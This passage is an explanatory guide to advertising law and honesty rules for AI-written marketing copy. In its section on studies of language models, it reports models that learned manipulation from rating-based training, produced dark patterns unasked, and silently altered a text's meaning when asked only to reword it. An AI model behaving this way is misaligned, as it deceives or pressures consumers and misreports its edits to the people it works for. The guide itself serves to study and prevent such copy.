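- Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
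- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A related ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Ordinary advertising rarely meets the last condition. Paying £40 for a leaky jacket is hard to describe as significant harm. A model that talked people with gambling debts into taking out expensive loans would be much more likely to meet the condition. The Act's preamble states that common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with the law are not harmful manipulation in themselves. In its guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission takes the same view of using AI to match advertisements to people's preferences, provided that the system doesn't also use banned techniques.

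Under the guidelines, a system can fall under the ban even if nobody designed it to manipulate people, for instance because it learned manipulative techniques from its training data or from reinforcement learning on human feedback. This is the part of the guidelines most relevant to developers who train on clicks. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated ratings learned to give harmful encouragement to the few users who rewarded it. If a company released such a system and it caused serious harm, the company could not escape the ban just by showing that it had trained the system only to get good ratings.

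### The United Kingdom

In April 2025 the consumer provisions of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced the regulations that had put the EU directive into British law. The Act has much the same structure. It covers misleading actions, misleading omissions, aggressive practices and the duty of professional diligence, and it lists 32 practices that are always unfair, including fake reviews.

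The Act differs from the directive in some ways that affect copy. Its definition of vulnerability includes a person's circumstances, so it can cover someone who has recently lost a partner or a job. An advertisement that gives a product and its price counts as an invitation to purchase and must include certain information, such as the total price with all unavoidable fees. Leaving that information out is illegal even if doing so would not have changed anyone's decision. The Competition and Markets Authority can decide without going to court that a company has broken these rules, and can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

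Most complaints about British advertisements go to the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), a self-regulatory body that applies the CAP Code, a set of rules written by the advertising industry's Committee of Advertising Practice. The code bans advertisements that materially mislead people but allows obvious exaggeration. It also requires advertisers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before publishing them, which is close to the American rule. Small print may clarify a claim but must not contradict it.

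The ASA can have an advertisement withdrawn, publish its ruling and refer persistent offenders to authorities with legal powers, but it can't impose fines. It applies the same code however an advertisement was produced, and has told advertisers that they remain primarily responsible even when software generates an entire campaign.

### One line of copy under three laws

Suppose a model writes this for the jacket shop: "The jacket parents trust to keep kids dry all day, £40 until midnight." The jacket stayed dry inside for three hours in the maker's test. This time, the price will still be £40 tomorrow, and the shop adds a compulsory £5 handling fee to every jacket.

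| Part of the copy | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| "keep kids dry all day" | Deceptive, because a three-hour test doesn't support this express claim | Misleading action about a main characteristic of the product | Misleading action, and a breach of the CAP Code's rule on evidence |
| "parents trust" | Probably puffery | Probably acceptable exaggeration | Probably puffery |
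| "until midnight" | Deceptive, with materiality presumed | Always unfair if the aim is to rush buyers | Always unfair if the aim is to rush buyers |
| "£40" | Probably deceptive, because the real price is £45 | Misleading if the missing fee is likely to affect a decision | Unlawful, with no need to show an effect on decisions |

The phrase "parents trust" is the hardest to judge. On its own it is vague praise, but next to a star rating it could suggest that the shop had asked its customers.

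All three systems would reject the advertisement and would probably accept "Three hours dry in steady rain, £45 including handling". They differ mostly in the proof they require. A British regulator needs only the advertisement and the shop's price list to show that the fee is missing, while an American one has to argue about what buyers would believe and whether it matters to them.

Jurisdictions can disagree about whether a health claim is lawful. Suppose a company has good trials showing that a new food ingredient supports the immune system. In the United States, it could rely on those trials to meet the FTC's standard. In the EU and the UK, a health claim about food generally needs official authorisation before use, however good the evidence is. A model that adapts one advertisement for all three markets could therefore make a claim that is unlawful in the UK, even if it keeps the meaning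 of the lawful American version.

### Why "the model wrote it" is no defence

None of the basic tests for misleading copy requires intent to mislead. The FTC asks whether an advertisement is likely to mislead, and evidence of intent only makes its case easier to prove. If a company meant to convey a false claim, for example, the FTC will presume that consumers could reasonably read the advertisement that way.

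The EU directive explicitly lets authorities stop a misleading practice without proving intention or negligence. An Austrian travel agency advertised that certain hotels were available only through it on particular dates. The hotels had promised this in their contracts but broke the promise. The Court of Justice held in 2013 that a false claim likely to affect customers' decisions was misleading even if the agency had taken proper care. Two years later, the court considered a Hungarian cable company that had given a customer the wrong date for the end of a billing period. It held that a single honest error affecting one customer could count as a misleading practice.

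An advertiser who publishes a claim that a model made up is in a weaker position than that travel agency, which had a contract to rely on. The advertiser usually has the product and the test report, and could have checked the copy against them.

Care and knowledge matter for some penalties. In a British criminal case, a trader can have a defence if the offence resulted from a mistake or another cause outside its control and it took all reasonable precautions. A shop would have some evidence of precautions if it had checked its model's copy against the product facts, but very little if it published everything automatically. The FTC also has to show knowledge before a court will impose fines under the fake-review rule. Careful checks can reduce a company's punishment, but they don't make a misleading advertisement lawful.

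### Who answers for the copy

The advertiser is almost always responsible for a misleading advertisement. It chooses to run the advertisement and profits from the sale. In the jacket example, the advertiser is the shop owner, even if the owner only pressed a button to accept Meta's suggestion.

The FTC requires advertising agencies, as well as advertisers, to have a reasonable basis for their claims, although in practice an agency's liability depends on its part in the advertisement and on what it knew or should have known. The EU directive covers anyone who acts on behalf of a trader, and agencies accept obligations under the CAP Code. An agency that uses a language model to write for a client therefore can't leave all the checking to the client.

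Platforms have traditionally had more protection, because the law treated them as carriers of other people's words. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields online services from many claims over content that someone else provided. In the EU, a service that hosts content is generally not liable for illegal material it doesn't know about. Both protections are harder to claim when the platform's own model writes the copy. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2011 that eBay could lose its protection if it had helped sellers optimise the presentation of their offers. Rewriting a seller's headline to get more clicks looks like that kind of help, though the court was not considering language models.

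In the United States, the FTC (2026) announced in September that it was considering whether to change its rule on the impersonation of governments and businesses because of platforms' role in promoting such scams. According to MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026), the FTC's notice criticises platforms that "profit from optimizing online ads for third parties", legitimate or not. *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Updating Impersonation Rule* (2026) reports that the announcement contained no specific changes to the rule. The proposal is limited to impersonation, so it wouldn't cover false claims about a jacket, but it suggests that the FTC no longer sees optimisation as a neutral service.

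A company that sells marketing tools must also be honest about them. In August the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000. The agency had accused them of deceiving customers about an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening". A developer that promises "compliant copy every time" is making an objective claim and needs evidence for it.

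The law is much less settled on whether a toolmaker is also liable for what its customers publish. The FTC has taken both sides in a single case.

### The Rytr case

Rytr sells an AI writing service that had a feature for writing reviews and testimonials. In September 2024, the FTC took action against Rytr and four other companies in a sweep called "Operation AI Comply", as Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* recounts.

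The FTC alleged that Rytr's feature could turn very little input into detailed reviews that sounded genuine. Some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of these reviews, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order*, and the FTC argued that the tool's "likely only use" was to help people deceive customers with fake reviews. Rytr, which hadn't posted any reviews itself, settled without admitting liability. In December 2024, a majority of commissioners approved an order that banned it from offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials. The order also imposed record-keeping and reporting duties, according to JD Supra's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider*.

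Two commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented, and Ferguson later became chairman. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review past orders that might unduly burden AI innovation. On 22 December 2025, the FTC set the Rytr order aside with the company's consent. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, this was the FTC's first action under the plan.

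The original case rested on two legal theories. The first, "means and instrumentalities", makes a company liable for giving others the means to mislead the public. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* describes three situations where the theory can apply and explains why the agency thought Rytr's case fitted none of them.

| When a supplier can be liable | Why the FTC decided in 2025 that Rytr was not |
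|---|---|
| It gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they use on consumers | The complaint didn't allege that Rytr itself had created such material, or that anyone had used a false review |
| Its product is inherently deceptive | The tool had legitimate uses, such as drafting a review for a customer to edit |
| It knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law | The complaint showed that some users generated many reviews, but not that Rytr knew of any unlawful use, or even that anyone had published the reviews |

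The second theory was unfairness. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh that injury. The FTC decided in 2025 that the complaint didn't show a likely injury and had dismissed the tool's benefits without evidence. Ferguson had argued in dissent that the case against Rytr would apply equally to makers of pencils, printers and word processors.

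The 2025 decision is strongest on the question of knowledge. Tens of thousands of reviews from one subscriber look suspicious, but the complaint didn't connect them to a single published fake. The comparison with pencils is less convincing, because a pencil doesn't supply details of an experience its user never had. The FTC's discussion of benefits is also weak, because it cites the tool's ability to produce genuine-sounding reviews quickly as a sign of legitimate use, and somebody faking reviews would value the same ability.

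No court ruled on either theory, so the case is a better guide to the current FTC's views than to the law. Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order* notes that the FTC has also said it will continue to pursue companies that use AI to break the law. Future commissioners could return to the 2024 position.

A general copywriting tool is easier to defend than Rytr's review feature because it has many more honest uses. However, a model trained on clicks could still fall under the first or third situation in the table. If it adds "free shipping" without being asked and shops publish the phrase, its developer looks more like a supplier of deceptive material than the maker of a general-purpose tool. If the developer's own tests show that the model often does this, it may also have reason to know what its customers will publish.

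Skipping such tests for that reason would be a poor strategy for a developer, because "reason to know" can cover warning signs that a company chose to ignore, and customer complaints could supply those signs even without tests. A developer that does test its model is in a better position if it fixes the problems it finds than if it does nothing.

### The FTC's proposed statement on AI

In July 2026, the FTC (2026) asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about AI and accuracy. Both commissioners voted in favour, and the comment period ended on 31 July. The FTC appears not to have issued a final version by early December.

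The FTC's proposal concerns AI companies that deceive their users. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the FTC would use Section 5 against companies that distort outputs to serve undisclosed objectives instead of those users request or reasonably expect. The FTC's announcement focuses on ideological objectives, but Arnold & Porter describes these as one example. On that reading, the proposal could cover a shopping assistant that secretly promotes sponsored books, as in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues.

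Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) reports that, under the proposal, AI hallucinations don't raise concerns under Section 5 by themselves, because they come from technical limits and not from design decisions. But this distinction concerns what an AI company owes its users, and nothing in the 1983 test excuses a shop that publishes a hallucinated claim to its customers.

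The most disputed part of the proposal concerns state laws. The FTC argues that federal law overrides state laws where they conflict with Section 5, and cites Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as an example of a law that may push companies to make their outputs less accurate. An executive order had directed the agency to address the issue. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* objects that the FTC barely argues for this conclusion, and the International Center for Law & Economics warned in its comments that the usual legal grounds for overriding state law fit the FTC Act poorly. The digital rights group EFF (2026), in a joint comment with other organisations, asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They argue that it would make the agency a judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough, in violation of the First Amendment.

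While that argument continues, the FTC is bringing routine cases over ordinary advertising copy. *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (October 13, 2026)* (2026) lists several from the first days of October. The FTC settled with a group of car dealers that it accused of advertising prices that left out mandatory fees, and joined Utah and Nevada in suing a contact lens retailer over similar claims. A copywriting model that drops a mandatory fee from a headline because the lower price gets more clicks would expose its user to the same kind of case.

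## Pressure without false statements: dark patterns in copy

A jacket advertisement can make no false claims and still hurry, shame or confuse parents into buying. Designers call such tricks dark patterns. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) traces the term to Brignull, who coined it in 2010 for tricks that make people buy or sign up for things they didn't mean to.

Brignull's list had eight types, and researchers and regulators soon produced lists of their own. Gray and colleagues later merged 11 sources into one scheme, which Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Deception at Scale*, summarise. It has five broad strategies:

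- Interface interference uses the design of a page to push people towards one choice.
- Forced action makes people complete an extra step, such as opening an account.
- Social engineering plays on social pressure and common biases.
- Sneaking hides or delays important information.
- Obstruction makes a task, such as cancelling, harder than it needs to be.

### Patterns that live in the wording

Many dark patterns, such as a greyed-out "decline" button, depend on layout, so a model that writes only copy can't produce them. The table lists the ones it can produce and how many cases of each Mathur and colleagues found on shopping sites.

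| Pattern | Example | Cases | What settles whether it is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | "Only 2 left" | 679 | The stock level, and when more will arrive |
| Urgency | "Sale ends soon" | 481 | Whether the offer really ends, and whether it comes straight back |
| Claims about other buyers | "35 people have this jacket in their basket" | 325 | The shop's own records |
| Shaming the person who declines | "No thanks, I like paying full price" | 169 | The text alone |
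| Hidden conditions | "Join our rain club free" | 19 | The full price and terms |
| Confusing questions | "Untick this box if you would rather not get our emails" | 9 | The text alone |

These six groups make up 1,682 of the 1,818 cases. A person could judge only 178 of them, or 11%, from the words alone. The rest depend on a fact about the shop, so software that sees only the copy can flag "Only 2 left" but can't tell whether the shop really has only two jackets.

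The wording gives some clues. "Sale ends soon" gives no date, and 49 of the low-stock messages gave no quantity. Shaming, which Brignull calls confirmshaming, is the easiest to spot because the insult is in the text itself. It appeared most often in pop-ups that offered a discount in exchange for an email address.

### How common they are, and how many are false

Mathur and colleagues built a program that visited 11,286 popular English-language online shops, opened up to five product pages on each, put products in the basket and headed towards the checkout. The program collected the text it encountered and grouped similar pieces, and the researchers read through the groups. They found dark patterns on 1,254 shops (about 11%), more often on the more popular ones.

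That figure is a minimum, because the search covered only text and only the path to a purchase. It is also old, since the list of shops is from 2018. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) cites a 2024 press report that put the share at three-quarters of the websites and apps in an FTC audit.

To find out which messages were false, the team had its program return to the shops every four hours for five days. Of the 393 countdown timers, 157 (40%) either restarted with the same offer or ran out while the offer continued. The team also read the code behind messages about other buyers and found that 29 of 313 were deceptive. Some shops used a random number generator to say how many people were looking at a product.

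Only 17 of the 632 low-stock messages were found to be false. Sixteen of those shops lowered the number on a fixed schedule, and the other picked a random number each time the page loaded. But the team excluded every shop whose number stayed the same between visits, so a shop that permanently displayed a false "Only 2 left" would have been missed. The actual share of false messages is probably higher, but these data don't show by how much.

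Some shops get these messages from outside companies. The team identified 22 companies that supplied ready-made dark patterns, and two of them openly advertised that they could show deceptive messages.

### What they do to buyers

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tested the effect of dark patterns by offering people a made-up identity-theft protection plan. Some participants saw a plain offer, some a few mild dark patterns, and some additional aggressive ones. Participants believed their own money was at stake, but the researchers took no payments and explained the deception afterwards, according to University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*.

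People who saw the mild version were more than twice as likely to end up with the plan as people who saw the plain offer, and those who saw the aggressive version were almost four times as likely. Only the aggressive version provoked a strong backlash. Less educated participants were significantly more susceptible to the mild version than better-educated ones.

Luguri and Strahilevitz conclude that the case for regulating mild dark patterns is particularly strong, because a company can profit from them without angering its customers. If a company trains a model on sign-ups, mild pressure would earn the model a large reward and draw few of the complaints that might have warned the company.

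The experiment doesn't show how much effect a single sentence has, because its dark patterns combined wording with extra steps for anyone who wanted to refuse, and the aggressive group saw more patterns as well as harsher ones. The most effective individual patterns were hidden information, trick questions and obstruction. A copywriting model can produce the first two without any control over the layout. Price made little difference when dark patterns were present.

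### What language models produce unasked

Chen and colleagues asked four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3) to write the code and text for 15 parts of a shopping site, such as a deals banner, a basket and a page for cancelling a membership. None of the prompts asked for deception. Some included nine business goals, such as maximising sales, some included seven principles of usable design, such as giving clear feedback, and the rest included neither. The researchers collected 1,080 components and had interaction designers label them using Gray's scheme.

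| Prompt | Components with at least one dark pattern |
|---|---|
| Business goals | 68.3% |
| Nothing added | 52.5% |
| Usability principles | 46.7% |

Naming business goals in the prompt clearly raised the rate of dark patterns. The rate was lower when the prompt named usability principles, but that difference could be chance. The prompt with business goals is much like what an ordinary shop might write, so a company can get dark patterns without wanting them. The rate also varied by model, from 46.3% for DeepSeek-V3 to 60.7% for Gemini, and by task. All 72 deals banners contained a dark pattern, compared with only 5.6% of search panels.

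These percentages overstate the problem for copy. Interface interference made up 63% of the cases, and the most common form was colour, such as a bright red button. The designers also read the models' explanations of their choices, so they could count a button as a dark pattern partly because the model said the colour would create urgency, even though shoppers might see an ordinary button.

Social engineering, which includes urgency, scarcity and shaming, accounted for 149 cases, so at most 14% of components contained any. Of the 210 additional cases that appeared with business goals, 175 were interface interference and 31 were social engineering. Some of the clearest verbal examples came from cancellation pages, including one that warned departing members they might lose their promotional price for good.

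Chen and colleagues also compared their results with the patterns Mathur and colleagues found on real shopping sites. Social engineering made up 14% of cases for the models and 91% on the sites. Chen and colleagues infer that models rely more on visual tricks than human designers do. That may be true, but Mathur and colleagues searched only text, so they would have missed most visual tricks. The models also wrote isolated components, which have less room than a full page for claims about other buyers.

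In a second study, the researchers tried to reduce the rate with better prompts, testing Gemini and DeepSeek on six of the component types. With the baseline prompt, 39 of the 72 generated components contained deceptive design. Telling the models to avoid deceptive design lowered this to 35, defining the term lowered it to 33, and listing human values such as informed consent and autonomy lowered it to 28. The overall differences could be due to chance. Nearly all the improvement came from Gemini, which went from 22 of 36 components to 11 with the list of values, while DeepSeek stayed at 17.

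Krauß and colleagues had found an even higher rate in whole pages. In their study, as Chen and colleagues describe it, 20 people used ChatGPT to build product or checkout pages and asked it to make purchases or newsletter sign-ups more likely. Every page contained at least one dark pattern, and the model, GPT-4, gave no warnings. This shows that dark patterns were easy to produce, but it gives only a rough idea of how often they would occur in general, because there were 20 pages and every task included a business goal.

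DarkBench, a 2025 benchmark by Kran and colleagues, is often cited alongside these audits, but it measures manipulation in a chatbot's own replies. Its 660 prompts are designed to bring out six kinds of manipulation, such as favouring the developer's products or encouraging users to become attached to the chatbot. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) likewise separates dark patterns in conversation from those in interfaces. The DarkBench category closest to copywriting is "sneaking", in which a model changes a text's meaning when the user asks only for a rewording. It was the most common of the six, appearing in 79% of the conversations that tested for it, across models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral. Advertisers often ask for rewordings, but their ordinary requests would probably lead to less sneaking than DarkBench's prompts, which were designed to produce it.

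All these models are at least a generation behind those on sale in December 2026, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the shopping audits with current models. A company choosing a model now would have to run its own test, using the business goals it puts in its prompts.

### The law on dark patterns

When a dark pattern pressures people without deceiving them, the US Federal Trade Commission can still challenge it as unfair. Built In's *How Much Can We Regulate Dark Patterns?* reports that such cases are harder to prosecute than deception cases. In the article, Strahilevitz says that "unfair" leaves more room for interpretation than "deceptive".

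The FTC's largest case of this kind ended in September 2025, when Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion. The agency had accused it of enrolling people in its Prime subscription without their consent and making it hard to cancel. The settlement also bars Amazon from making people decline Prime by pressing a button that says they don't want free shipping. But the FTC relied partly on a separate law about online subscriptions, so the case doesn't settle whether a shaming line in an ordinary advertisement is unfair.

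In the European Union, Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bans online platforms from designing their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users. It does little about advertising copy. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the article applies only to platforms and excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already covers. The article therefore does not cover a jacket shop with its own website.

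On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) to close this gap. The Act would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, while keeping the existing rules on misleading and aggressive practices. Article 10 would ban any trader from running an online interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers.

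An annex would list patterns that are always illegal. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Euronews counted ten, including false low-stock claims, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups. Free trials could no longer turn into paid plans unless the customer actively agreed. In cases that affect consumers across the EU, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

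A shop's product page and pop-ups are clearly part of an interface. Article 10 might not cover the shop's headline in someone else's news feed, but the rules carried over from the directive would.

The Commission could add to the list of banned interface patterns without a new law. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this power but argue that it should extend to the whole list of banned practices, including those offline. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the law enters into force, so the directive still governs copy written today.

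### When the jacket really is selling out

Sellers object that scarcity and deadlines are often real, and that people want to know about them. If a shop has two jackets left in a child's size, a parent who plans to buy on Friday is better off knowing on Tuesday. A ban on all urgent wording would stop the shop from telling them.

The objection is sound and exposes a weakness in the prevalence figures. Mathur and colleagues count every low-stock message as a dark pattern, whether or not it is true, partly because scarcity makes people value a product more without their noticing. Their figures therefore don't separate shops that report their real stock from shops that display randomly generated numbers. The proposed EU ban covers only false claims about stock.

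Even a true message is useful only if the shop would have left it out had the facts been different. Suppose one in ten of a shop's products is about to sell out. If "Almost gone" appears only on those, a parent who sees it on a jacket learns that the jacket is scarce. If it appears on every product, the chance that the jacket is scarce is still one in ten, and the message adds pressure but no information. Of the 47 high-demand messages that Mathur and colleagues found, 38 appeared regardless of the product.

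Even an accurate stock count can mislead. "Only 2 left" on a jacket suggests that a shopper who waits will miss out, which is false if 200 more arrive tomorrow or if the shop releases 50 a day from a full warehouse. Repeated sales can mislead in the same way. One mattress shop in the crawl ran a "flash sale" with a countdown, but most of the discounted products stayed the same from day to day.

Honest copy can give a stock number or a date if the shop's records support it and the buyer would really lose something by waiting. For example, "Two left in age 5–6, next delivery in March" is acceptable, but adding "your child is counting on you" would pressure the buyer with guilt.

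Even a plain statement that a product is scarce puts some pressure on readers, since scarcity attracts people whether or not they need the product. A shop can't remove that pressure without withholding the information, but it can avoid adding to it.

A copywriting model has a more basic problem, because it usually has no access to live stock figures. If it writes "Only 2 left" without them, it is guessing, and even a correct guess can become false when the next delivery arrives.

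## Writing an honesty specification

An honesty specification is a set of written rules on what copy may claim, imply and omit, and what pressure it may put on readers. The legal tests are too open to interpretation to serve as these rules, because they depend on what a reasonable or average consumer would believe, and two careful reviewers can disagree about that. A good specification replaces as many of those judgments as possible with narrower questions that both reviewers would answer the same way.

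Writing an honesty specification is harder than it sounds. *A Multi-Stage Workflow for the Review of Marketing Content* (Purpura, Chen and Shinde, 2026) describes a system at the bank Capital One in which a model decides whether a draft breaks a requirement and explains why. In the paper's example, the draft offers a current account with "no monthly maintenance fees for the first six months". The requirement is to disclose fees "clearly and conspicuously", give the date a waived fee will start, and make the full terms easy to find.

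One reviewer might accept "the first six months" as a date, while another might insist on a day and a month. They might also disagree about what "conspicuously" means. The requirement would work better as three separate questions. Does the draft give the monthly fee as an amount? Does it say when the fee starts, either as a date or as a number of months after opening? Does it link to the full list of fees? If the draft fails, the writer also knows which part to fix.

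### A bicycle light and its fact file

Suppose a shop sells a bicycle front light called the Lark. Its brief to the copywriting model is "Sell the Lark to people who cycle to work. Stress brightness, battery life and price. Keep it friendly." The shop also keeps a fact file of claims it can prove.

| Fact | Document |
|---|---|
| On the high setting, the light gives 800 lumens for 2 hours | Laboratory report |
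| On the flash setting, it gives 100 lumens for 20 hours | Laboratory report |
| It keeps working after splashes from every direction, but nobody has tested it under water | Laboratory report |
| It costs £35 including delivery, and the shop has no plan to change the price | Price list |
| The box contains the light and a mount, but no USB-C charging cable | Packing list |
| A customer, R. Patel, paid full price, wrote "Clips on in seconds" and agreed to let the shop quote it | Order and review records |

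The shop's product page is less accurate. It reads "800 lumens. Up to 20 hours of light. Fully waterproof. £35 delivered."

### Rules by type of statement

| Type | Rule | Evidence required | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective claim | Claim no more than the document supports, under the same conditions | Test report, product specification or shop records | Delete the claim or narrow it to what the shop can prove |
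| Number | Give the conditions with the figure, and include every unavoidable fee in a price | The document that contains the figure | Delete the number |
| Comparison | Name the rival products and the measure | A recent test or price check that covers both sides | Delete it, and give the product's own figure instead |
| Implied claim | Treat what a typical buyer would conclude as if the advertisement had stated it | The same as for a stated claim | Reword until the implication goes, or cut the line |
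| Testimonial | Quote a real customer on their own experience, and disclose any gift | The original review, proof of purchase and permission | Delete it, and never write a substitute |
| Urgency | Give a date or stock figure, and only if buyers lose something by waiting | A price schedule or live stock count | Delete it |
| Omission | Mention any limit that would cost buyers extra money or stop them using the product as they expect | A list of the product's known limits | Hold the advertisement until the shop supplies the list |
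| Puffery | Allow it if no test could prove it wrong and it doesn't strengthen a doubtful claim | None | If a reviewer can describe a test, treat it as an objective claim |

A line that belongs to several types must pass the rule for each. If reviewers disagree about the type, the stricter rule applies.

If a model replaces an unsupported claim with a vaguer one, the specification should treat the two as the same claim unless the new wording clearly promises less. A model that can't support "waterproof" might write "weatherproof" or "storm-ready" instead, but cyclists reading the ad would expect much the same from all three.

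Reviewers are most likely to disagree about implied claims, since an advertisement can suggest many things. The fact file makes the task more manageable because the reviewer can take each limit in it and ask whether a commuter who saw only the advertisement would expect something better. For the Lark, the reviewer asks whether the commuter would expect more than two hours at full brightness, protection from more than splashes, or a cable in the box. These questions won't catch a false impression that nobody thought of, so the shop needs to add new questions when customers complain.

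The omission rule also needs a cut-off, because an advertisement can't include every detail. Most commuters already own a USB-C cable that can charge the Lark, so the shop can disclose only on the product page that the light comes without one. If the Lark needed a special £12 cable, the shop would have to mention that in the advertisement.

### Six lines for the Lark

Suppose the model offers six lines.

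| Candidate line | Verdict | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| "800 lumens. Up to 20 hours of light." | Fails as an implied claim | "800 lumens for 2 hours, or a 100-lumen flash for 20." |
| "The moon is considering early retirement." | Passes as puffery | None needed |
| "£35 this weekend only." | Fails as urgency | "£35, delivery included." |
| "Fully waterproof." | Fails as an objective claim | "Keeps working when splashed from any direction." |
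| "Brighter than any other light at this price." | Fails as a comparison | "800 lumens for £35." |
| "'I finally feel safe riding home.' Jo, Leeds" | Fails as a testimonial | "'Clips on in seconds.' R. Patel, customer" |

Everything in the first line is true, including "up to", but a commuter would probably conclude that the light gives 800 lumens for 20 hours, when the battery lasts only two hours at full brightness. The rewrite is longer and less impressive, but a cyclist with a 90-minute ride home can tell from it that the light will last the trip.

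The line about the moon considering retirement is a joke that no test could disprove. It implies that the light is bright, which the laboratory report supports.

The shop could make the weekend deadline real by raising the price on Monday and keeping it there. That is the shop's decision, and the model should never invent an offer for the shop to honour.

The comparison might be true, but the shop has no evidence for it. The rewrite gives readers two figures they can compare with other lights. The last line fails because the shop has no record of a customer called Jo, so asking the model to make the quotation more modest wouldn't help.

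### Testing the rules on reviewers

Before relying on the rules, a company can have two people separately judge the same few hundred lines. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *INTERACTOR*, did something similar at the Chinese search company Baidu, where they kept revising the instructions for a model that checks advertisements until the model agreed with human annotators on more than 80% of 200 randomly chosen examples.

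How good 80% is depends on how many lines pass. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, allows for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of lines on which the reviewers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. If each reviewer passes half the lines, they would agree on 50% by chance, so 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.6. If each passes 80% of the lines, they would agree on 68% by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so the same 80% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.38. In the second case, the reviewers may be agreeing mainly on easy lines.

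The reviewers' disagreements are the most useful result. If reviewers keep disagreeing about testimonials, the company should rewrite the testimonial rule and test it on new lines of copy. High agreement doesn't prove a rule is right, since two reviewers can miss the same false implication.

### Strict support

Under strict support, copy may claim only what the landing page states. Wei and colleagues' instructions apply this standard. The checking model lists every brand name and every specific function, figure, price, offer and time-sensitive commitment in the description, then looks for each on the landing page and records either the basis or "not found". If any item is missing, the whole description fails. The model may not use outside knowledge or assume that a feature is likely, but it may accept different wording with exactly the same meaning, such as "warranty period of 36 months"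 for "3-year warranty".

A platform has good reasons to choose this standard. Baidu's system serves more than 140,000 advertisers, and Baidu has their pages but not their test reports. Reviewers can apply the rule quickly and get a definite answer, and it catches inventions such as the Lark's weekend deadline.

Even so, a checker can apply a clear rule inconsistently. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a description of electric pianos promised free shipping and a limited-time discount. The landing-page text printed with the example mentions neither. The checking model rejected the free shipping claim, but the discount stayed in the final version even though the instructions cover time-sensitive commitments.

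The Lark shows a deeper problem with strict support, which can pass misleading copy and block the corrections. "Fully waterproof" passes because the product page repeats the false claim. "800 lumens. Up to 20 hours of light" passes because both phrases are on the page. The honest rewrites of these two lines would fail until the shop fixed its page, because the page doesn't mention two hours, the flash setting or splashes.

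Baidu's advertisements also include general knowledge from web pages, such as an explanation of a product category. Wei and colleagues have separate rules requiring this information to come from the retrieved page, be of a suitable kind and fit the advertised service, but no rule requires the page to be correct. A general fact can also imply a claim about the product. If a true statistic about night-time crashes appeared beside the Lark, readers might conclude that the light had been shown to prevent them. The shop would need evidence for that conclusion as well as for the statistic.

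### Net impression

The alternative is to compare the advertisement's net impression with the evidence. This test is closer to the law, and both "Fully waterproof" and the misleading battery line fail it.

The difficulty is finding out what people believe. The shop could show the advertisement to 100 commuters and ask how long the light lasts at full brightness. Some people would guess 20 hours without seeing the battery claim, so another 100 should see a control version that leaves it out. Suppose 34 people in the first group and 12 in the second answer "20 hours". The advertisement then misleads an estimated 22% of readers, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 33%. The specification would also have to set a limit on the percentage misled, because the FTC's phrase "significant minority" doesn't specify one.

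No shop will survey readers about every headline. A model can answer the questions about the product's limits instead, but its answers are guesses about how human readers would respond, so they should occasionally be checked against surveys. Judging copy by its net impression also gives reviewers more room to disagree, and an advertiser whose copy fails may reasonably complain that it couldn't have predicted the verdict.

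The two standards work best in sequence, with the fact file rather than the landing page as the source. The reviewer first looks for a document that supports each explicit claim, which is quick and removes most inventions. The reviewer then applies the questions about limits to the remaining lines, reading them as part of the complete advertisement with its picture. Finally, the reviewer compares the advertisement with the landing page, and if they conflict, the shop corrects whichever is wrong before anything runs.

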